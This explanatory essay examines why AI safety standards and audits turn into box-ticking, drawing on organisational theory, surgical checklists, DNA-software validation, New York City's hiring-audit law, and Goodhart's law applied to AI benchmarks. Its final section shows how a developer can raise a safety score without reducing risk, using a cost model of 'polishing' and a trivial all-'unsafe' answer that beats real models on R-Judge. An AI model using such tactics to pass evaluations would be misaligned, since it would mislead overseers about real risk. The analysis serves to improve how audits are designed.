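# How AI safety standards and audits become box-ticking, and what keeps them responsive to practice

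## What standards, audits and safety frameworks do, and what box-ticking means

AI safety standards and audits turn a general aim, such as preventing AI systems from harming the people they affect, into something a developer can do and someone else can check. A standard is a written set of requirements or methods for judging a product, process or organisation. An audit assesses a system or organisation against stated expectations so that others can hold the people responsible to account. The largest AI developers also publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

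Critics of all these instruments complain of box-ticking, where a company meets the formal requirements without serving their purpose. Much of the best thinking about box-ticking comes from people who studied schools, hospitals and accountants long before anyone audited an AI model.

### From a public aim to a checked result

If legislators want software that sorts job applications not to discriminate, somebody has to turn that aim into requirements. In the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the legislators did part of this themselves. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), the Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to have a risk management system, sound data handling, technical documentation and logs. The Act mostly leaves open how good the data must be or how thorough the risk management,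 and technical standards fill in the detail. One existing standard, the international ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, covers how an organisation should manage its AI work, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and when managers review the arrangements. It doesn't limit what an AI system may do.

After the developer applies the requirements, someone checks the system. A conformity assessment establishes whether it meets the requirements, and either the provider or an outside body may carry it out. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, the provider of our hiring software will have to complete one, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark before selling it. An evaluation is narrower and tests what a system can do or tends to do, for instance by counting how many hacking exercises a language model solves. An audit may include evaluations, but it can also examine records,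 staff and decisions, and the auditor does not need the company's approval. Verma and colleagues give the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that audited COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending in the American justice system, and reported bias against defendants of colour.

The last step is to act on the result, which does not always happen. In her talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025), Miranda Bogen, who started an AI governance lab at a civil society organisation, described cases in which a test revealed a problem and the people responsible found it interesting but went ahead anyway. She wants the parties to agree beforehand what will happen if the result is bad.

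A safety framework puts this whole chain inside one company, which states the aim, writes the requirements, applies them and decides what follows. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, names levels of capability at which a model could do severe harm, and describes tests and precautions for them. Outsiders do some of the checking if the company or the law lets them in. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer might argue that a model is too poor at hacking to do serious damage, and cite evaluation results. Safety cases belong mainly to the checking stage, where the assessor looks for weaknesses in the argument instead of going through a fixed list.

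People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest, and Bogen thinks this does harm. Her team analysed, by her estimate, "probably like hundreds" of assessment efforts and sorted them by scope and independence. Some people use "red teaming" to mean having a varied group probe a system to see what goes wrong, while others mean trying one known line of attack. A legislator who requires red teaming without specifying which kind may get the cheaper one. Companies can then cite the exercise as proof of diligence, and the public gets what she calls "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence".

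### Three complaints under one name

The term "box-ticking" conflates three problems that have different causes and need different remedies: rigidity, decoupling, and the treatment of political questions as technical ones.

Rigidity means that the requirements fit the case badly and nobody can adjust them in time. For example, a rule might make a developer repeat the same month of tests after every minor update to a model. Staff run the tests as required and report them accurately, and the tests catch what they should, but the developer still wastes weeks testing changes that could not have mattered.

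Decoupling is a gap between what an organisation says it does and what it does, or between what it does and the result people wanted. It can happen even when the rules are flexible. A company may have a loosely worded safety policy that it can rewrite whenever it likes, and its engineers may still skip the testing it calls for when a launch date is near.

The political complaint is about who decides. Suppose a committee of engineers sets the largest acceptable difference between a hiring tool's error rates for men and for women. The committee updates the limit every year, developers meet it, and the difference shrinks. The standard is neither rigid nor decoupled, but a few specialists have decided how much unequal treatment is tolerable, and the job applicants had no say. Critics raise this objection particularly against Europe's harmonised standards, which standards bodies write at the European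 Commission's request to give detail to EU law.

### Why paper and practice part ways

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) established the term "decoupling" in the study of organisations. It distinguishes an organisation's formal structure (its departments, policies and programmes) from its daily work. It argues that organisations often adopt structures because the law, professional opinion and the public regard them as marks of a proper organisation, whereas the usual explanation was that structures coordinate the work. A firm that has them gains legitimacy and money whether or not the work improves. For example, it puts up No Smoking signs, enforced or not, because a firm without them looks negligent. It also pays for econometric analyses that perhaps nobody reads or believes, because they reassure investors and help managers show after a failure that they had been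 prudent.

Such structures can interfere with the work. General rules fit particular jobs badly, and rules from different sources contradict each other. An organisation that enforced them all would only document its own inconsistencies. On this account, it therefore lets its work diverge from its formal structure. Managers delegate to professionals and do not supervise them closely. Goals become vague, and the organisation counts activity instead of results; hospitals, for example, "treat, not cure, patients". Inspection becomes a ceremony in which accrediting agencies and boards take credentials at face value, because that is a more stable arrangement than checking the work itself.

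Meyer and Rowan did not think the display was fraudulent, though people who cite the article for its cynicism tend to leave this out. They wrote that staff who believe in the formal structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. The article is also theoretical, with propositions for others to test. It does suggest that trouble is more likely where results are hard to inspect. Customers and governments can inspect a car, Meyer and Rowan observed, but nobody can so easily discredit a high school graduate. AI safety looks more like the school's case, since a buyer cannot see that a model is safe and a year without accidents proves little. The article also briefly touches on the other two complaints, noting that organisations adapt more slowly as agreements pile up and that modern rules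 "identify various social purposes as technical ones".

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, examined the spread of auditing far beyond company accounts. He described organisations that rearrange themselves to suit inspectors, whereas Meyer and Rowan described organisations that keep inspectors away from the work. Power's organisations produce records, procedures and indicators that an auditor can examine, and the auditor ends up examining those. In 1996 he had called audit "an active process of making things auditable", a line that Verma and colleagues quote.

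Verma and colleagues want more auditability, which is what Power worried about. By auditability they mean that the data, decisions and processes behind an AI system are available and traceable, and they consider it necessary for any serious oversight. They report that AI developers often see documentation as optional and a waste of time. An auditor has nothing to check if a company keeps no records, but if the company writes its records for her, she may have nothing else to go on. Going by what Verma and colleagues describe, a shortage of records is for now the more common problem in AI.

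Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that the familiar gap between policy and practice had hidden a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends. Demands for accountability and transparency push organisations to do what their policies say, but the policies may still not achieve their purpose. Bromley and Powell held that organisations trying to monitor activities with unclear effects become more complex internally, reform themselves continually, and often divert resources from their main goals.

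The same distinction applies to AI. If a developer promises to test every model for its usefulness to weapon-makers and then releases one untested, there is a gap between policy and practice. Another developer may test every model as promised but use tests that fail to detect what a determined user could get out of it, which is a gap between means and ends. An auditor who asks only whether the tests took place won't discover the second problem.

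Worse, closing one gap can widen the other. Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, made this argument about sustainability labels on goods such as timber, fish and coffee. He called a field opaque when observers struggle to see what firms do, trace effects to causes and measure results. Firms in such a field can easily adopt a standard in name only, so rule-makers write concrete, uniform rules with strong incentives, and firms comply. But an opaque field is also complicated and varied, so uniform rules suit many cases badly and leave firms little room to use their judgement. Compliance rises, but the standard may well achieve less. Wijen thought rule-makers could reduce this trade-off, though not remove it, by getting firms to take on the goal as their own and by allowing special rules for special settings. His paper is conceptual, and the studies of sustainability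 standards he reviewed found effects ranging from clear benefit to none or worse. Still, AI safety fits his description of an opaque field fairly well, and anyone who proposes to cure box-ticking with stricter and more detailed rules ought to answer his argument.

### What a fixed list is good for

Checklists are still useful. If every company answers the same question in the same way, outsiders can compare the answers. Bogen credits New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software with making such comparisons possible, but doubts that they will find new forms of discrimination. A checklist also reminds competent people of steps they might forget on a busy day. And it makes a company's promises specific enough to check. If a company promises to run four named tests before each release, anyone with access to the records can find out whether it did, whereas nobody can refute a claim to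 take safety seriously.

Surgery provides both the best-known evidence for checklists and the best-known disappointment with them. The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, including the patient's identity, the site of the operation, antibiotics and the sponge count. The operating team confirms the items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the list in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared patients treated before the hospitals introduced the list with different patients treated afterwards in the same operating rooms. Each hospital had a local investigator in charge and its administration's support. The researchers told each team where its practice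 had fallen short, helped with training and let the team adapt the list to its own routine.

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) treated this as a natural experiment, comparing operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The study used administrative health records and adjusted for differences between patients.

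| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Size, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% fell to 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65%, no significant change |
| Complications | 11.0% fell to 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82%, no significant change |
| Adherence | All six measured safety steps: 34.2% of patients before, 56.7% after | Hospitals' own reports: 98% or more after June 2010 |

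Deaths fell by about half where teams took all six steps for only slightly more than half of their patients, and hardly changed where hospitals reported near-perfect use. The two adherence figures measure different things.

One explanation is that Ontario's staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote the editorial accompanying the study, and The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, ran its report under the heading "Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely". Urbach and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory, and the odds of death fell only for patients whose checklists were fully completed. They add that selection probably explains much of that pattern.

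Urbach's data give little support to his suggestion, made to the trade magazine HospiMedica, that a mandate may not achieve what motivated hospitals achieve on their own. Hospitals that adopted the list early, and were presumably more motivated, did no better than those that adopted it late, and 97 of the 101 hospitals had run some training or special programme to introduce it.

Alternatively, the checklist may do less than the first study implied. Neither study had a control group. People work more carefully when they know that researchers are studying them, although Haynes and colleagues found that an observer in the room made no difference to their result. Their patients were also at higher risk than patients in Ontario, where three in five operations were day surgery. At their four hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance, while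 complications clearly fell. The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from 20% lower odds of death to 3% higher, which allows for a modest benefit but rules out a halving.

This contrast doesn't show whether Ontario had a gap between policy and practice or between means and ends. Finding out would have required observers in the operating rooms. But the contrast does show that a province can report almost complete compliance without any measurable gain for patients. Conversely, outcomes improved at one of the eight hospitals in the first study, although its teams never completed all six steps for any patient, before or after they began using the checklist. The share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96% and complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, but an inspector who counted only cases with all six steps completed would have recorded no progress.

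## How audits can meet their requirements and still miss the problem

Nobody observed how Ontario's surgical teams used their checklists, but software audits can leave a better record. Where the reports are public, an outsider can compare them with the auditors' rules to see what the auditors left out and whether the rules allowed it. Researchers have done this for software that analyses DNA from crime scenes and software that screens job applicants. Neither resembles a large language model, but both cases start from the kind of rule that people now propose for AI, which is to test the system and record the result.

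### DNA software and its standard

A swab from a shoe or a door handle often carries DNA from several people. To find out whether a suspect is one of them, American forensic laboratories increasingly use probabilistic genotyping software, which compares the mixture with the suspect's DNA profile and calculates a likelihood ratio. The ratio measures how much more probable the DNA data would be under one hypothesis, for example that the DNA came from the suspect and two unknown people, than under another, such as that it came from three unknown people. A ratio of 1,000 means that the data would be a thousand times more probable if the suspect had contributed than if he had not. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis that he contributed, and a ratio below 1 supports the alternative. A false positive is a ratio above 1 for someone who contributed nothing, and a false negative is a ratio below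 1 for a real contributor.

The ratio also depends on several judgements the analyst has to enter, above all how many people contributed to the mixture. A wrong estimate can change the result a great deal.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines how laboratories test this software before using it in criminal cases. A laboratory runs the software on samples whose contributors it already knows and sees how often the results are wrong. Forensic scientists call this internal validation. It should establish an operational range, meaning the kinds of sample for which the laboratory has shown that the software performs acceptably. The range might include only samples with up to four contributors, for example, or with at least a certain amount of DNA. Courts have excluded results outside a laboratory's range, and at least one has counted compliance with the relevant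 standard in the software's favour.

That standard is ASB 018, which the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published in 2020. Jin and colleagues examined its first edition. They treat an internal validation as an audit because the laboratory assesses the software against stated expectations and others rely on the laboratory's verdict.

### Five reports that could pass

The study used five validation reports, more than 280 pages in all, from a public repository that laboratories contribute to voluntarily. Two came from New York City's medical examiner, and one each from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the Palm Beach sheriff's office and the Maryland State Police. All five were about STRmix, one of the two leading programs. Its makers said in March 2025 that 91 American laboratories were using it.

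Jin and colleagues listed every requirement that ASB 018 places on an internal validation, identifying each by the word "shall". They turned the requirements into questions, such as whether any part of the report dealt with the software's precision, and chose the most permissive reading where the wording was ambiguous. Jin then searched each of the five reports for passages that answered the questions. Some requirements were met simply because a report existed. She found suitable passages for the rest, so all five reports could count as compliant.

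The team then used the standard's text and its official factsheet to work out what the standard was meant to achieve at each of five stages of an audit: choosing what to examine, setting expectations, measuring performance, judging the results and communicating them. They labelled passages in the reports that fell short of those aims, grouped the labels into themes, and searched the standard for the wording that had allowed each shortfall. They found shortfalls at all five stages.

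The laboratories should have tested the software together with the analyst, since a court sees the product of both. Maryland and Palm Beach instead gave the software the true number of contributors, which nobody knows in a real case. In New York's 2021 report, analysts underestimated that number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the laboratory connected several false negatives with that mistake. The same laboratory maintained that a trained analyst would notice odd intermediate results and rerun the software, but it did not test whether analysts do notice. In Colorado, a covering memo and a copyright notice suggest that the software's developer carried out some or all of the validation, so any human judgements in it may not have come from the laboratory's own staff.

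ASB 018 defines validation as checking that a system meets its "predetermined specifications", yet the reports rarely gave any. All five state that the ratio for a true contributor "should be high", but none gives a figure. In Maryland's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". Those rates may be good enough, but the laboratory had not named a rate that would count as failure, and it did not discuss whether a prosecutor or a defence lawyer would accept the rates.

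The laboratories' measurements were often limited. Maryland used a single four-person sample to check whether repeated runs on one sample gave similar ratios, whereas New York in 2021 used eight samples with two to five contributors. Palm Beach did not run this test on the new version and instead cited its validation of an older version and its other experiments. In all five validations, the laboratories checked accuracy, meaning agreement with a ratio calculated by hand or by another program, only on DNA from one person. Such DNA is among the easiest material to test, and ASB 018 also names simple two-person mixtures as suitable. No laboratory explained why the number of samples it tested was sufficient.

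The most important stage was judging the results, because a validation is supposed to establish when analysts should not use the software. None of the five reports ruled out any kind of sample because of the errors it documented. New York's first report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". After several false negatives, Colorado's laboratory advised analysts to "exhibit caution". Some laboratories decided to report middling ratios as inconclusive, and New York's did so for ratios between 0.001 and 1,000. This screens out weak false positives but not extreme ones. Jin and colleagues describe extreme false positives as common in marginal samples when an innocent person happens to share much of a true contributor's profile.

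Finally, an outsider would struggle to check the work. The laboratories described their test samples as "varying" in DNA amount and mixture proportions, often without giving figures. In its first report, New York's laboratory gave the ratios for people who had not contributed DNA as very low or zero. The plots in the appendix show several false positives among them, but the laboratory did not print the values.

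### What "address" and "consider" allow

Much of this depends on how a few words are read. The table lists some of ASB 018's wording, the least that satisfied it on the permissive reading, and what the standard's purpose would have required.

| Wording | The least that satisfies it | What the purpose needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Some part of the report deals with each | A level of acceptable performance, fixed before the test |
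| "Consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors | Some part of the report looks at an effect on the software | A measure of how often a wrong number produces a wrong result |
| Perform "sufficient" studies of variability | Two samples that capture one source of variability | A criterion for how many samples are enough |
| Use samples that "represent" the intended casework | Any passage suggesting that the laboratory chose suitable samples | A written statement of the casework the laboratory intends to do |

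A laboratory can enter a wrong number of contributors and record only whether the ratio went up or down. It has then considered the effect, but it still doesn't know how often the mistake would implicate the wrong person.

Undefined terms cause a similar problem. ASB 018 describes validation as a way to determine the system's "limitations". According to the factsheet, these set the range of DNA profiles on which the program works. The standard does not define the word or require a laboratory to list the limitations it finds, and an assessor checks compliance against the standard, not the factsheet. The standard does define "probabilistic genotyping system", but as software, or software and hardware, which leaves out the analyst. It also puts performance and user inputs in separate clauses, so a laboratory can satisfy each with a separate experiment and never measure how the analyst's choices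 affect the error rate.

Jin and colleagues recommend that drafters ask, for each requirement, what is the least anyone could do to meet it. Drafters should then specify who must do the work, the minimum they must do, and any earlier step the requirement depends on. Each laboratory would still set its own permitted error rate and decide which samples to test, including whether to test five-person mixtures, but it would have to state these choices in a form that a test result could contradict. Jin and colleagues also recommend that people other than the standard's users help write it, particularly defence lawyers, because laboratories have reason to prefer wording that fits what they already do.

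Some evidence supports that suspicion. Three of the five reports predate ASB 018, a fourth does not mention it, and only Maryland's claims compliance. If four reports could pass without anyone having tried to follow the standard, it probably required little that was new. But this also means the study can show only what ASB 018 permits, not that it made anyone's testing worse.

The sample is small and not random. Going by the makers' figures, there should be around a hundred such reports, but the repository held only five, all on the same software and many worded similarly because laboratories used the developer's template. A laboratory may also have done more than it wrote down. The study deliberately read the standard permissively to find the widest gap the text allows, and an accreditation body might well read "sufficient" more strictly. It also had to reconstruct some of the standard's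 aims, because the board never listed them. Two of the study's five authors often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software, and their experience shaped which practices the study looked for. These are good reasons not to generalise about American DNA laboratories, but they matter less for the finding about the text, because anyone can check that ASB 018 gives no criterion for "sufficient".

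### A law with its own arithmetic

New York City's Local Law 144 specifies much more exactly what an auditor must calculate. Since July 2023 it has barred employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides that rate by the selection rate of the most selected group to get the impact ratio. For tools that only give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. The law requires these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

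People usually judge an impact ratio by the four-fifths rule, a guideline from American federal employment law. A ratio below 0.8, meaning a selection rate less than four-fifths of the highest group's, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and Local Law 144 does not impose it or any other threshold. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that city guidance does not require employers to act on an audit's results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaching this law, though it might breach others.

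Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.42/0.50, or 0.84, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Suppose another 50 people applied without giving their sex, and the tool selected 10 of them. The auditor has to report how many such people there were but leaves them out of the calculation. The published ratio is therefore still 0.84, although the true ratio depends on how many of the 50 applicants, and of the 10 selected, were women.

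| Who the 50 were | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, left out | 50 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.84 |
| All women | 50 of 100 | 52 of 150 | 0.69 |
| All men | 60 of 150 | 42 of 100 | 0.95 |
| The 10 selected were men, the 40 rejected were women | 60 of 110 | 42 of 140 | 0.55 |

If all 50 were men, women would come out slightly ahead. The last row is worse than both the "all women" and "all men" cases, so an auditor who tried only those two would not have found the full range of possible results. The auditor has followed the law in all four rows.

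### Missing, pooled and invented data

Many real audits have this problem. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from the law's first sixteen months, a total of 116 audits in 44 published reports. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

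To see how much the missing data could matter, Gerchick and colleagues took each group in turn, assumed that all the applicants with missing data belonged to it, and calculated the highest and lowest ratios then possible. They found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is unlikely to be true, and when they assumed instead that those applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures include every ratio that could be below 0.8 given the published data, so they don't show that this many tools discriminate. Auditors could easily fix part of this problem by reporting how many of the unidentified applicants the tool selected, which the law does not currently require.

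Auditors have more control over which data go into the audit than over missing answers, which are at least partly the applicants' doing. About three-quarters of the reports used historical data, or records of real applicants. When there is too little historical data, the law accepts "test data", which it defines as any data that is not historical. Sixteen percent of the reports relied on test data, and the researchers could not identify the type of data in the remaining 9%. One set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. In another case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number function. An employer could post the result as its bias audit, even though random scores don't measure how a tool treats people.

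Historical data can mislead too, because the law lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Employers set different cut-offs. If one interviews the top half of candidates and another only the top tenth, the pooled ratio may describe neither. Gerchick and colleagues warn that a pooled audit may contain little or none of the employer's own data, and that a reader usually can't tell. They found identical results in audits posted by different employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer. All the duplicates came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, and nearly all concerned tools from one vendor, HireVue. The cause is unclear, but it may be legal pooling.

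Using the median for scoring tools has a similar fault. If women are as likely as men to score above the median but rarely reach the top tenth, the required figures will look excellent even though an employer that interviews only the top tenth will turn most women away.

Some auditors drew conclusions that the data could not support. One declared that tools had "passed" its tests even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor declared a failure. Still, 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always in a comparison involving race. Without the law, the public would probably have seen few of these figures.

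### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Most employers published nothing. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits in the autumn of 2023 as job seekers might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found that 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice about their tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

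The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, so the data do not show that about 95% of employers were breaking it. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The law may therefore cover one employer and not another that uses identical software, depending on how much weight their managers give the score. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot see how it uses the score.

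Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". When a job seeker finds no audit, the employer may have no such tool, or may have one that it believes the law doesn't cover. It may still be looking for an auditor, or be withholding a finished audit on legal advice. It may also have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. An outsider can therefore count only the employers that comply. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

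The published audits may also be the ones with better results. Of the 386 impact ratios they reported, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would violate the four-fifths rule, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8. They cannot prove that employers hide bad results, but employers have a clear incentive to do so. They put the maximum fine for non-compliance at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case that relied on a published ratio could cost much more. The incentive may have grown since December 2025, when New York State amended its human rights law to recognise expressly that a practice can be discriminatory by its effect, without any intent.

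The later collection of 116 audits looks worse than the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386. But the later figure counts audits with at least one low ratio, and an audit contains many ratios, so the two results may be closer than they appear.

### What the enforcers found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work. The compliance website RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, at 32 companies, the Comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed, while the department had found one. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and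 criticised the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews.

These figures count instances, not companies, and the instances are only potential breaches because a missing audit breaks the law only if the law covers the tool. Even so, two public bodies applied the same law to the same companies and reached very different counts. When officials read a requirement so differently, an employer has little idea whether it complies. The difference also means that a clean review from the department was weak evidence that a company had complied, let alone that its tool was fair.

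DCI Consulting, the auditing firm behind the duplicate results, reported in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department had promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In 2026 the department got a more combative commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans for 71 more posts in a staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. On 1 October the department and two other city agencies warned that a company "cannot avoid responsibility" by saying it relied on an algorithm, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026).

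All this makes serious enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, but does not show that it has begun. The largest case that WilmerHale reports, a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, was about delivery workers' pay. Additional investigators could find employers that failed to post a required audit. They could also demand the records that show how much weight an employer gives to a score, which would help end null compliance. But they could not take action over an audit that is uninformative if it meets the law's requirements.

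### Vague text and exact text

Vague audit requirements let weak audits pass, but when requirements are exact, auditors do what is listed and tend to neglect the rest. They may also lose the freedom to follow up what looks wrong in a particular case. In Wijen's work on sustainability labels, for example, detailed rules raised compliance but suited many cases badly.

ASB 018 is mostly vague, but its few exact passages are too narrow. One requires test samples to represent real casework in the number of contributors, the proportions of the mixture and the amount of DNA. It omits genetic markers that contributors share, although the standard's own definition of a realistic sample mentions them. Relatives share many markers, which makes false positives more likely. Yet three of the five reports contain no sign that the laboratory designed a test for mixtures of relatives. Two of the three were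 finished before the standard came out, so the requirement did not cause the omission, but it does let all three pass.

Local Law 144 is partly the opposite case. It names sex and race, and almost every audit in Gerchick and colleagues' collection covered only those categories, leaving out age and disability, which are also long-standing grounds for hiring discrimination. It sets the median as a threshold, so auditors report on a cutoff that employers may never use. But the worst failures come from the law's loosely worded parts. Employers can exempt themselves because "substantially assist" depends on facts that only they know, and random numbers can serve as test data because the law defines test data only by what it is not.

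Even the exact part of the law left some questions open. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, but 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, for instance when a group was very small, and one sentence in the law could have settled this.

A drafter can ease this dilemma by being exact about some things and leaving others open. Exactness is probably most useful in the duty that Jin and colleagues propose, which requires the assessed party to commit itself before the test. A laboratory would write down the error rate it will accept and the samples it plans to analyse. Similarly, an employer would state the cut-off it uses, and the auditor would calculate the ratios at that cut-off as well as at the median. For an AI developer, a duty to "consider" misuse has the same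 weakness as ASB 018, and a duty to report the score on one named test has the same weakness as the impact ratio. A duty to state in advance which result would stop a release would largely avoid both weaknesses.

Neither study tested this remedy, and it has drawbacks. If every laboratory picks its own limit, outsiders will find it harder to compare laboratories, and some laboratories will pick lenient limits. A laboratory that thinks a false negative rate of 16% is acceptable could set its limit at 20% beforehand. But the limit would then be in writing, and a defence lawyer could ask the laboratory to justify it.

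## When audit scores stop tracking risk

A developer that sets its pass mark in advance can't easily explain away a bad result, but it can still try to raise its score instead of reducing the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies and governments partly rely on evaluations when they decide whether to release a model. Many of these are benchmarks, fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score can stop tracking risk because someone games it, but this also happens when everyone involved is honest.

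### Goodhart's law and the multitask problem

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone puts pressure on them "for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The usual version today is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

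Suppose developers who take safety seriously tend to do well on a certain voluntary test. A regulator notices this and makes passing the test a condition of release. Every developer now has a reason to raise its score in whatever way is easiest, and some of those ways do nothing for safety. Soon the careless developers score as well as the careful ones, and the regulator can no longer use the test to tell them apart.

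*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts four ways a measure can stop tracking its goal, as distinguished by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Gaming is only one of them. A measure may also be an imperfect guide, so that a coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets tall players but not the best ones. It may work in the ordinary range and fail at the extremes. Or the measure and the goal may share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are both long and good because they are informative. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.

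In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed jobs in which an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. If pay depends on the measured tasks, the worker takes time away from the others. A teacher paid by exam results, for instance, will drill pupils for the exam and neglect whatever it doesn't cover. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage than to reward one part of the job strongly. An AI developer has the same incentive as the teacher if a model's release depends on a few scores, while its safety also depends on work that no test covers.

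### What polishing saves

Suppose a model needs 12 points to pass a test. Each unit of money spent on real safety work adds 1 point, and each unit spent on polishing, meaning work that helps only on this test, adds 3. Passing costs 12 units through safety work and 4 through polishing, so polishing saves 8. A developer that cares only about cost will polish unless the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds 8. That chance has to be above 20% if the penalty is 40 units, and above 80% if it is 10.

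The saving depends on the test as well:

| | Cost by safety work | Cost by polishing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points to pass, polishing yields 3 per unit | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Pass mark raised to 24 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Better test, polishing yields 1.5 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Polishing yields no more than safety work | 12 | 12 | 0 |

If a regulator doubles the pass mark and changes nothing else, it also doubles the reward for raising scores without reducing risk. Making scores harder to raise this way lowers that reward and reduces the amount of enforcement needed.

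The example leaves out several things. Safety work may prevent some losses, and if 12 units of it spare the developer 8 units of losses from accidents, lawsuits and lost customers, polishing no longer saves anything. Many engineers also care about safety whether or not it benefits the developer. Both kinds of work probably get harder as the easy gains run out, so a real developer would do some of each. The chance of getting caught may rise with the amount of polishing, and random re-checks could raise it further. A developer can also do both kinds of work at once, for instance by training its model to refuse a type of dangerous request that happens to be on the test.

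A model can earn some points on a safety benchmark without assessing risk. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark with 571 records of AI agents, which are systems that use tools and take actions. The model being tested judges whether each record is unsafe. The benchmark's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the records the model calls unsafe really are, and how many of the unsafe records it catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.527 on the first share and 1 on the second. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

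Wang and colleagues don't claim that any developer has used this trick. The problem is the choice of score, which is easy to fix. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe records and the accuracy on unsafe ones, so giving the same answer for every record scores only 0.5, the same as random guessing.

### Right about the part, wrong about the company

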